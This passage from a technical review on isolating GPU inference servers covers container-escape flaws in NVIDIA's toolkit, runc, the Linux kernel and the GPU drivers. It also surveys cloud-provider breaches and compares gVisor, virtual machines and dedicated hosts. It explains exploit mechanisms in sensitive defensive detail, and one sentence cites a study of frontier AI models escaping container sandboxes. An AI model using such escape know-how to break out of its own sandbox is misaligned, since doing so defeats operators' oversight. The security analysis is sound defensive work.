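The other flaw, CVE-2025-23266, is simpler. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit ran one of its setup programs at a stage where programs inherit environment variables from the container image. One such variable makes a Linux program load an extra library when it starts. An attacker could set this variable in an image that included a malicious library, and the setup program would run the library's code as root on the host. The image definition needed only three lines. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Operators who couldn't update could turn off the setup step that caused it.

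Both attacks require control of the container image. An attacker who breaks into a running vLLM server with a malformed video gets in after the toolkit has finished running, and can't edit the environment variables in the container's configuration. CVE-2024-0132 might become usable if the operator restarts the same container instead of creating a new one, because the attacker's changes to its files would remain. A read-only image prevents this. For an operator who builds their own images, these flaws are probably less dangerous than one would expect from their scores.

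These flaws become more dangerous if an attacker can tamper with the images first. Wiz's researchers could have overwritten other customers' images in a shared registry at Hugging Face. Wiz also notes that an attacker could trick a developer into running a malicious image, whether or not the host is reachable from the internet.

The fixes haven't eliminated this type of error from the toolkit. *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry published in July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records another flaw in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5.

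### One flaw at three providers

Cloud services that run customers' containers on GPUs let every customer control an image. Wiz's researchers used this to try CVE-2024-0132 on several of these services. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) compares the results at Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate, where the researchers ran the exploit as ordinary customers. The exploit had a minor impact at one provider. At another, the researchers reached other systems and alerted the provider's defenders. At the third, they took over the whole service.

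The complete takeover was of DigitalOcean's Paperspace. Slides from another talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho show that after the escape they searched the host's files and found Kubernetes credentials. These worked across the whole 727-machine cluster and gave access to customers' secrets, models and source code.

At Replicate, the researchers found the password to a central Redis database through files on the host. They had previously reached Replicate's request queue by inserting commands into a neighbouring container's connection, and Replicate had since encrypted that traffic. The encryption didn't prevent the new attack, because an attacker on the host can read the password itself. This access fell short of control of the cluster, but the slides list the prompts and results of public and private models as potentially exposed, along with the ability to interfere with them.

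Azure was therefore the provider with the minor impact. According to a published summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's comparison, the service was Azure Container Instances, and the researchers gained no access to other customers. The summary also says that more than ten providers were affected, so these three, which the researchers picked for their contrast, are not a representative sample.

The flaw was the same at all three providers, so the outcomes must have differed because of what the researchers could reach after escaping the container. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) conclude this too, and attribute the difference to the providers' architecture and security practices. At Paperspace, one machine held the keys to hundreds of others, and at Replicate it held the key to a database that served many customers. Azure's design is less well documented, but the researchers evidently didn't reach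 anyone else's data there.

This suggests that an operator should assume the container isn't there when deciding what each host may hold. A machine that runs one customer's inference server needs credentials for that server's work, but not a password that opens every customer's queue. The operator can limit those credentials without knowing which flaw the next attacker will use.

Azure's layers of isolation limited one escape but did not stop a later, different attack on the GPU version of Azure Container Instances. *Lost in Normalization* (2026), the abstract of a Black Hat talk, describes this attack and calls the design "seemingly secure" and multi-layered. A misconfiguration exposed the container image of an internal Kubernetes component, and the researchers found two new flaws in its code. They used the flaws to steal other customers' registry credentials, then gained permission to overwrite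 images in a registry that the service itself used. Azure retired the service shortly after they reported this.

### The program that builds the container

runc carries out the steps that hide the host's files, and it also has to protect the container's `/proc` directory. Even a fresh `/proc` contains some settings that apply to the whole kernel. One of them names the program that the kernel runs when a process crashes. The kernel starts this program outside the container with full rights over the host, so anyone who can change the setting can take over the machine. runc blocks containers from writing to such files.

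Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three ways around this protection:

- CVE-2025-31133: runc hides a file by mounting the container's empty device, `/dev/null`, over it. If an attacker has replaced that device with a symbolic link to a kernel setting, runc mounts the setting instead and makes it writable.
- CVE-2025-52565: runc can make the same mistake while it sets up the container's console.
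- CVE-2025-52881: runc writes a label to `/proc` that tells AppArmor or SELinux, two further access-control systems in the kernel, how to restrict the container. An attacker can redirect this write to a harmless file, so that the restrictions never apply, or to a file that crashes the host. Sarai considers it plausible that an attacker could also use it to take over the host.

By this stage, runc has already removed the host's file tree from the container, so an attacker can't use these flaws to mount the host's files directly. This provides very little protection, because the attacker can still access the kernel's settings.

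All three attacks require a container with a custom mount configuration, and Sarai says that operators who don't run untrusted images are safe from them. An attacker who takes over a server after it has started would normally be too late to use them. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, notes that image build instructions can also contain such mounts, so a machine that builds inference server images from other people's instructions is at risk too.

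The kernel checks ordinary file permissions on these settings, so a container process can write to them only if it is root on the host. Using a user namespace or running the process as an ordinary user inside the container therefore blocks the `/dev/null` and console attacks. The redirected write is harder to stop because runc does the writing, usually as root. Running runc without root rights blocks most of it.

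AppArmor and SELinux were less reliable. The default AppArmor profile stops the `/dev/null` attack, and the default SELinux policy should stop the console attack, but an attacker can first use the redirected write to disable either one.

The launch recipe runs the server as an ordinary user in a user namespace and starts Podman without root rights, so it would probably have withstood all three attacks. Podman often uses crun instead of runc, but Sarai reports that crun had similar flaws. LXC, an older container system, also appeared to have some similar bugs. Its developers don't count such bugs as security flaws because they consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure.

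The runc developers knew that writes could be redirected and had discussed the problem at conferences as future work. They were still preparing a broader defence when other researchers reported the flaw. Fixing all three flaws took more than 20 patches.

### Kernel flaws that any code can reach

An attacker can exploit a kernel flaw even without any influence over how the container started. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is the clearest recent example.

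The kernel keeps the contents of recently read files in memory, in the page cache. The whole machine shares one page cache, and namespaces don't divide it. Containers built from the same base image often share the underlying files, so they also share the cached copies. This is normally safe because a container gets its own copy of a shared file before changing it.

Copy Fail works without that step. In 2017, developers sped up part of the kernel's encryption code by having it work directly on its input instead of a separate copy. A process could make that input include the cached contents of a file it was only allowed to read. The kernel then wrote four bytes into those cached contents, and an attacker could repeat this to change more.

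In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) describes two attacks from an ordinary, unprivileged container. In one, the attacker alters a Python file that a neighbouring container shares, and the neighbour runs the altered code when it next loads the file. In the other, the attacker alters the host's copy of runc, which the host later runs as root. Im used the second attack to open a shell on the host, a machine in Amazon's cloud.

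The attack on runc worked because its developers had changed an earlier fix. After a flaw in 2019 let containers overwrite runc, they made it copy itself privately before each use. They later replaced the copy with a read-only mount of the host's file, which saved memory by sharing the page cache. Copy Fail could write to the page cache despite the read-only mount. The attacker still has to wait for runc to enter the container, for example when an administrator opens a shell there to investigate a break-in.

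The same weakness should apply to model weights. If several servers on a machine read the same weights file through read-only mounts, an attacker in one could change the cached copy, and another might then load the altered weights. The file on disk would stay the same, so checking it against a known checksum wouldn't necessarily reveal the change.

A user namespace doesn't stop Copy Fail, because the attack needs no capabilities. Im lists a seccomp filter as an effective defence if it blocks the type of socket that gives access to the encryption code. Docker (2026) added this block to its default filter, but an older system call could create the same socket. That call stores its arguments in memory, where a seccomp filter can't read them, so Docker blocked the call completely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs.

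Docker Engine 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that check the socket when the kernel creates it. Hosts that use neither system remain open to the attack through the older call until they get a fixed kernel. An inference server normally has no 32-bit programs, so its operator has good reason to replace the default filter with a custom one that blocks both routes.

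Operators have less they can adjust to protect against CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in the kernel's code for Unix sockets. Processes can use these sockets to pass each other open files and other sockets. When the only remaining references to a group of sockets come from within the group, a cleanup routine in the kernel frees their memory. A new reference could become visible to this routine just before the kernel queued the message that carried it. If the routine ran in that interval, it could free part of a group but keep a pointer to the freed part. On its next run, it would follow that pointer into the freed memory. An attacker who controls what that memory contains can become root on the host.

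The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that the default seccomp filters of Docker and Kubernetes allow Unix sockets. Tightening the filter to block them is hardly practical for the recipe's server, because a Unix socket is its only connection to the gateway. The attack needs only a vulnerable kernel and code running in the container, without special capabilities or a new user namespace.

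The kernel's developers fixed the flaw on 6 August 2026. The security company DepthFirst published a working exploit for Ubuntu 26.04 on 22 September, 47 days later, before Ubuntu had released the fix. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, cautions that the exploit may need changes to work on other kernels, and found no confirmed attacks at the time. Even an operator who installed every Ubuntu update promptly would have been vulnerable throughout those 47 days.

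AI tools helped find both kernel flaws. Automated scanning found Copy Fail in about an hour, according to InfoQ (2026), and a related set of flaws called Dirty Frag became public eight days after Copy Fail did. DepthFirst's own AI model found the Unix socket flaw, and a researcher at OpenAI reported it independently. Copy Fail had been in the kernel for nine years, so the run of discoveries in 2026 may reflect better searching rather than a less secure kernel. But attackers can use similar tools, so operators can't take much comfort from how long a flaw went unnoticed.

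### Kernel flaws that need extra rights

An attacker can reach some kernel flaws only if they have a capability or can create a user namespace. One such flaw, CVE-2026-23111, is in nf_tables, the kernel's firewall code, where a stray character reversed a check. An attacker who can create a user namespace can reach the faulty code and use it to go from a compromised container to control of the host (The Hacker News, 2026).

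The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026) covers four flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed. Three of them also work only if ordinary users can create user namespaces.

Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes CVE-2025-38617, a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for raw network packets that dates from 2005. Exploiting it requires CAP_NET_RAW, the capability that let Wiz's researchers read a neighbouring container's traffic at Replicate. Docker grants this capability by default, and an attacker without it can get it by creating a user namespace. Calif's exploit escaped from the container and gained full control of the machine.

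The launch recipe removes all capabilities, and a seccomp filter modelled on the one from mistral.rs stops the server from creating namespaces. Together these settings should block the routes these flaws depend on, even on an unpatched kernel. The evidence supports both sides of the argument over user namespaces, because running the server in one would have blocked two of the runc attacks, but letting the server create more would have exposed it to flaws like the one in nf_tables.

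### The GPU driver

An inference server can't avoid the GPU driver as easily as it can avoid the firewall code. The security company Quarkslab found two flaws in the nvidia and nvidia-uvm modules of the open-source version of NVIDIA's Linux driver. An ordinary process could trigger them by sending requests to the driver's device files, and Quarkslab demonstrated an attack that could read and write the kernel's memory. An attacker who can do that can generally remove any restriction the kernel imposes.

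Quarkslab ran the attack from an ordinary local process, not from a container. But a GPU container has the same device files, and a seccomp filter has to allow the system call that carries requests to them. A user namespace wouldn't stop the attack either if the device files' permissions let the server open them. Senges's final configuration, which uses Vulkan and leaves out nvidia-uvm, would have kept the attacker from reaching one of the two modules. Any use of the card requires the other module, nvidia, so the operator has to rely on driver updates to protect it.

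Such updates have continued. *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026), an entry from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, describes a flaw from May in the driver's kernel code that could give a user improper access to GPU resources. Possible consequences include running code and gaining further privileges. The entry records no known exploitation.

Attackers don't always need a flaw in these components. Microsoft reports that GPU machines in its managed Kubernetes service often run privileged containers, so compromising one of these containers frequently gives access to the machine "without any escape technique". No vulnerability database counts these cases. Microsoft describes the privileges as an architectural necessity, but Senges's container used a GPU without root rights on the host, so at least a single inference server can run without them.

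## Tests of how well containers hold, and what stronger isolation costs

Researchers have also run collections of known exploits against containers and recorded which protection stopped each one. None of these exploits attacked an inference server, but they test the kernel features the launch recipe relies on.

### Eighty-eight exploits against Docker

In 2018, Lin, Lei and colleagues tested Docker's default settings in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*. They took the 100 newest Linux exploits from each of four categories in Exploit-db, a public database. Removing exploits for desktop programs such as browsers left 223. They discarded near-duplicates and exploits that failed on ordinary Linux, then ran the remaining 88. They tested flaws in ordinary programs by running the program in a container and attacking it from outside, and kernel flaws by running the exploit inside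 the container.

| Effect of the exploit | Worked on ordinary Linux | Still worked with Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Taking remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Denial of service | 15 | 11 |
| Gaining root privileges | 37 | 4 |

In total, 50 of the 88 exploits, or 57%, still worked. The table counts one of them twice because it had two effects. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath, 2026), a survey of cloud security, gives 57% as the share of flaws that can "breach containers". That is misleading, because most of the 50 exploits attacked a program inside the container and never left it, and only six targeted the kernel.

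Docker stopped none of the 31 remote-control exploits, which are the closest match to a full compromise of an inference server. It did much better against the 37 exploits that try to gain root. Capabilities, seccomp filters and mandatory access control (rules that an administrator sets through AppArmor or SELinux) stopped 32 of them. Namespaces and control groups stopped eight, but the other protections would have stopped seven of those anyway. The eighth was an attack through a USB music device that the container couldn't see.

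Capabilities made the largest difference. An attacker who became root in the container got only the 14 capabilities that Docker grants by default, out of the 38 that Linux had at the time. When Lin and colleagues added one more, CAP_NET_ADMIN, the number of successful root exploits rose from four to 11. The launch recipe's server has no capabilities.

The protections also depend on each other. Some exploits worked by rewriting the system's password file, but the mount namespace limited them to the container's copy. The same exploits succeed if the operator mounts the host's copy in the container or grants the container every capability. In 2026, Copy Fail bypassed this kind of protection by altering host files through the shared page cache.

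Every container in the test had mount, PID and network namespaces, so these results can't be compared with results for containers that lacked them to judge how much namespaces help. The researchers tested whether exploits could take over a program, leak data, crash something or gain root. They didn't test whether an attacker could read a neighbour's files, signal its processes or connect to services on the host's loopback address, which these namespaces are meant to prevent.

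The percentages are also dated. They come from 2016 and 2017 exploits, tested in containers without a user namespace or a GPU. The result on resource limits is still useful. Docker set no limits on memory or processor time by default, and adding them stopped five more denial-of-service attacks.

### Nine escapes and the user namespace

Baviskar and colleagues also cite a test in which user namespaces blocked seven of nine container escapes. The test comes from a 2021 study by Reeves, Tian and colleagues, *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, which covers 59 published flaws in 11 container runtimes. Public exploits existed for 28 of the flaws. Nine exploits, covering 13 flaws, led to an escape.

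In all nine cases, some part of the host had leaked into the container, such as an open file descriptor, a control socket with weak access checks, or a host program that ran inside the container and loaded the attacker's files. The researchers assumed the attacker was already root in the container. With a user namespace, that root user had only an ordinary user's rights over whatever had leaked, and seven exploits failed.

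The other two exploited a program that ran as root on the host and relied on files the attacker could change. In one, an attacker with two containers swapped a directory while runc was mounting a volume, before the container was fully set up. Reeves and colleagues recommended a separate fix for this in runc. The survey mistakenly presents that fix as the defence that blocked the seven.

One of the seven exploits worked only if the attacker's container shared the host's network namespace, which is direct evidence for giving containers a separate one. The exploit connected to an abstract Unix socket belonging to containerd, a program that manages containers, and used it to start a new container with full privileges.

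Nine exploits are a small sample, and none of them attacked the kernel. *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary*, by Edera, a company that sells isolation based on virtual machines, argues the opposite case and counts 40 flaws in kernel code that user namespaces expose to containers. The two findings are compatible, and the recipe's strict seccomp filter and lack of capabilities should keep containers from reaching most of that code.

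More recent work has concentrated on those filters. According to Baviskar and colleagues, the tool Confine analysed 150 Docker images and blocked at least 145 system calls they didn't need, which neutralised 51 known kernel flaws. Such tools work less well for interpreted languages and for libraries that a program loads while running. vLLM uses both, so its operator would probably have to record the system calls it makes under real use. The survey also describes a study of five commercial container platforms, some of which had turned seccomp off. Escaping them was still difficult, partly because attackers had little access to the host's files.

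In another study in the survey, containers got around their control groups by having processes outside those groups do work for them. The containers exceeded their resource limits by up to 200 times and cut the performance of neighbouring containers by 95%.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute to show that capable AI models now exploit known weaknesses planted in containers. Attackers can therefore find configuration errors quickly and cheaply.

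### What plain namespaces cost

Namespaces add very little delay. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) found that creating them took about 8 milliseconds, less than 1.5% of the 568 milliseconds a small container took to start. Sending traffic through a separate network namespace instead of the host's added 0.04 to 0.06 milliseconds.

Senges's server generated about 217 tokens per second, or one every 4.6 milliseconds. Even if the network delay applied to every token separately, the server would be only about 1% slower. Speed is therefore a poor reason to put a single-machine inference server on the host's network. It is a better reason when a model is split across machines, because they exchange far more data.

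Khan found one large slowdown, in the layered file system that holds a container's image. The median speed for writing a big file there was 1.1 MB per second, compared with 194 MB per second on a mounted volume. The recipe avoids this because its image is read-only and its cache is a volume.

These measurements come from small cloud machines and images of up to 155 MB. Khan didn't test Podman, and warns that CUDA images, which are much larger, may behave differently.

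### Three stronger boundaries

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the host's kernel has three main alternatives.

| Boundary | What the attacker must break | What GPU access still exposes | Where the cost figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's kernel | The GPU driver in the host's kernel | Agents and general software |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The hypervisor or a virtual device | The card, its firmware and its links to other cards | Training jobs; language models, but only in comparisons between virtual machines |
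| Dedicated machine | Other machines' defences, over the network | The whole machine, including its firmware | Prices |

### gVisor

gVisor runs a second kernel, the Sentry, as an ordinary program. When the inference server makes a system call, gVisor sends it to the Sentry, which has its own code for files, networking and namespaces. A seccomp filter allows the Sentry to make only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker with a Linux kernel exploit would therefore usually run into the Sentry's code instead. They would have to take over the Sentry first, then find a flaw in the host's kernel that the permitted calls can reach.

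The GPU provides a way around most of this isolation. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the Sentry copies each GPU request and passes it almost unchanged to NVIDIA's driver on the host. The Sentry blocks request types it doesn't recognise, so an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw in an unusual driver function. But the functions that CUDA needs are reachable, and gVisor doesn't check which memory they tell the GPU to use. The developers tell users to keep the driver updated with or without gVisor.

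That advice can be hard to follow, since gVisor supports only certain driver versions and the match must be exact. An operator may have to wait for gVisor to support a driver that contains a security fix. gVisor also conflicts with the configurations described earlier. It doesn't provide the device files that control MIG partitions, and by default it disables Vulkan, which Senges used to leave out nvidia-uvm. It works with NVIDIA's container runtime only in the older "legacy" mode, so the operator might have to give up CDI, which avoids one of the flaws in NVIDIA's container tools.

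According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations on the processor run at full speed and the Sentry needs a mostly fixed amount of extra memory, but system calls, networking and some file operations are slower. The developers describe the overhead for GPU work as negligible but give no figures. Negligible overhead is plausible for a program that spends most of its time waiting for the GPU, but vLLM's processes exchange messages over sockets while they generate text, so its overhead could be higher than a simpler program's.

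The most recent figures, from *Caging the Agents* (2026), are for agents rather than inference servers. Running gVisor on Kubernetes added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20% to 40% longer. This hardly affected the agents, which spent most of their time waiting for a model. An inference server reads its weights when it starts, so if loading 60 GB normally takes 30 seconds, the slower reads would add 6 to 12 seconds to each start and nothing afterwards.

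### Virtual machines with a GPU

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct control of a physical card, so NVIDIA's driver runs in the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host's. For an inference server, this is the main advantage over gVisor, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver controls only the virtual machine, which may contain little besides the server they had already compromised.

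To get further, they need a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the virtual devices it provides. Baviskar and colleagues describe a testing tool that found 35 previously unknown flaws of this kind in QEMU and VirtualBox, two widely used programs for running virtual machines. One of the nine escapes in the user namespace study used a directory shared with the host to get out of Kata Containers, which runs each Kubernetes pod in a virtual machine. An operator who shares the weights directory this way leaves part of the boundary open, and copying the weights to a virtual disk instead would close it.

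The GPU itself is a further risk because it can read and write main memory without going through the processor, so an IOMMU has to confine it to the memory of its own virtual machine. In *We Were Wrong About GPUs*, Fly.io, a cloud company that rented out GPUs in lightweight virtual machines, calls a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral", since customers run any code they like on it and cards often exchange data directly with each other. As a precaution, Fly.io put its GPUs on separate servers. Hardware damage is also a risk, because permanent memory faults like those GPUThor caused would still be there for the card's next user.

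Lightweight virtual machines start quickly because they leave out most virtual hardware, sometimes including what a GPU needs. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) notes that Firecracker, Amazon's program for running them, has no GPU support. Fly.io normally used Firecracker, so it switched to Intel's Cloud Hypervisor for GPUs. It then spent months trying and failing to make NVIDIA's software for splitting a GPU work there, and even edited the closed-source driver to identify Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU. QEMU itself would have worked, but Fly.io wanted machines that start in milliseconds.

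A customer's forum post, *GPU migration*, reported that Fly.io would end its GPU service on 31 July 2026. The summary of its talk *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (2025) suggests that too few developers wanted GPUs, and there is no sign that the isolation failed.

*MaLV-OS* (2025) compares a virtual machine with a physical one that had the same memory and number of processor cores. Passthrough made training 13% slower on average. The worst slowdown was 37%, for an image model on eight GPUs, because the processor couldn't prepare the images fast enough. An inference server for text needs less processor work, so it might slow down less, but one that decodes images or video might not.

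Measurements with language models mostly address a narrower question. They compare an ordinary virtual machine with one in confidential mode, which also encrypts data in use:

- With vLLM on H100 cards, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a cost of less than 10%, which shrinks as the server handles more requests together.
- On an H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model: a high cost for small batches that fell as they grew.
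- On an H100 that kept switching between models, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, measured 45% to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode. The main cause was encryption while loading each model.
- On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell cards, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports almost equal speed after changes to software and settings.

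These results are good evidence that inference servers run well in virtual machines. But both setups in each comparison already use a hypervisor, so the results don't measure how much speed an operator would lose by moving from a container to a virtual machine.

Slower starts are a weak reason to avoid virtual machines for large models, because an extra second is small compared with the time it takes to load 60 GB of weights. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) found that a Docker container took 381 milliseconds to start and that Edera's virtual machines took 740 milliseconds longer. Moore and Zenla work for Edera and tested general software without GPUs, so a virtual machine with a large card attached could well take longer.

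Memory may be a bigger nuisance. Each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel, and passthrough normally makes the host reserve all of the virtual machine's memory in advance. Other programs then can't use the memory the server leaves idle.

### Dedicated machines

A dedicated machine runs one inference server and nothing else of value. An attacker might break out of the container as easily as on a shared machine, but would find no other workloads' files or processes on the host. To do more damage, they would have to attack other machines over the network.

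This works only if the host holds few credentials. At Paperspace, one machine's credentials worked across a cluster of 727, and giving each customer a physical machine wouldn't have changed that. The operator should also move the gateway to another host. In Senges's deployment, the gateway and the inference server share a host, so an attacker who escaped the container could read every user's traffic even after the operator replaced the inference server.

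GPU access puts the whole machine at risk, since a driver flaw can give an attacker control of the host's kernel. The attacker might then alter firmware, the software stored in the hardware, and those changes can survive reinstalling the operating system. An operator who passes machines from one customer to another has to check for altered firmware.

Dedicating a machine to one model adds no software that would slow the server down, so the cost is mostly unused capacity. That cost is very low for a model that fills all eight of a machine's GPUs, but for a small model that needs a seventh of one GPU, the same policy could multiply the hardware bill.

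Operators who rent from a cloud can get stronger isolation without maintaining new software, because most cloud machines are already virtual machines. If they run one inference server per rented machine, the provider's hypervisor separates that server from everything else. Running more virtual machines inside a rented one is harder. Moore and Zenla point out that the provider has to either support nested virtualization or rent out a physical machine, which at Amazon starts at more than $4 an hour.

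### Containers as the only barrier

Ben Sasson and Riancho's advice against relying on containers alone has wide support among researchers. Moore and Zenla argue that if containers share a kernel, a single flaw in it is enough for an escape, however many restrictions the operator adds. An NVIDIA engineer quoted by Superuser goes further, counting even gVisor and Firecracker among the tools that only "reduce the blast radius". Large companies seem to agree that containers alone aren't enough, since Marchand and colleagues write that the biggest inference providers typically use gVisor or lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker. Firecracker can't attach a GPU, however, so this can't fully describe the servers that hold the weights.

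Operators also have reasons to stay with containers. Senges expected virtual machines to be slower and harder to manage. Fly.io concedes that it would have had much less trouble with NVIDIA's drivers if its customers had shared one Linux kernel. A company that runs a single trusted model has no other customers on the machine to protect. gVisor's developers say that sandboxing a database may add little, because the valuable data is already inside the sandbox. An inference server likewise holds its own weights and prompts, and none of the three boundaries would hide them from an attacker in the server.

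Much of the disagreement arises because people have different machines in mind. If a host runs code from strangers, or servers for several customers, the kernel and GPU driver flaws of 2026 are a strong argument for separate virtual machines. On a host with one model and few credentials, an attacker who escapes the container gains much less, and the operator's time is probably better spent on limiting outbound traffic.

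Some of this evidence comes from software other than inference servers. Researchers have measured the speed of language-model servers in virtual machines, and Senges measured the speed of one in a container. But the exploit collections targeted general programs, kernels and container runtimes, and the gVisor figures come from agents. A direct test would run vLLM with a GPU in a hardened container, in gVisor and in a virtual machine, then try the same exploits and requests on all three.
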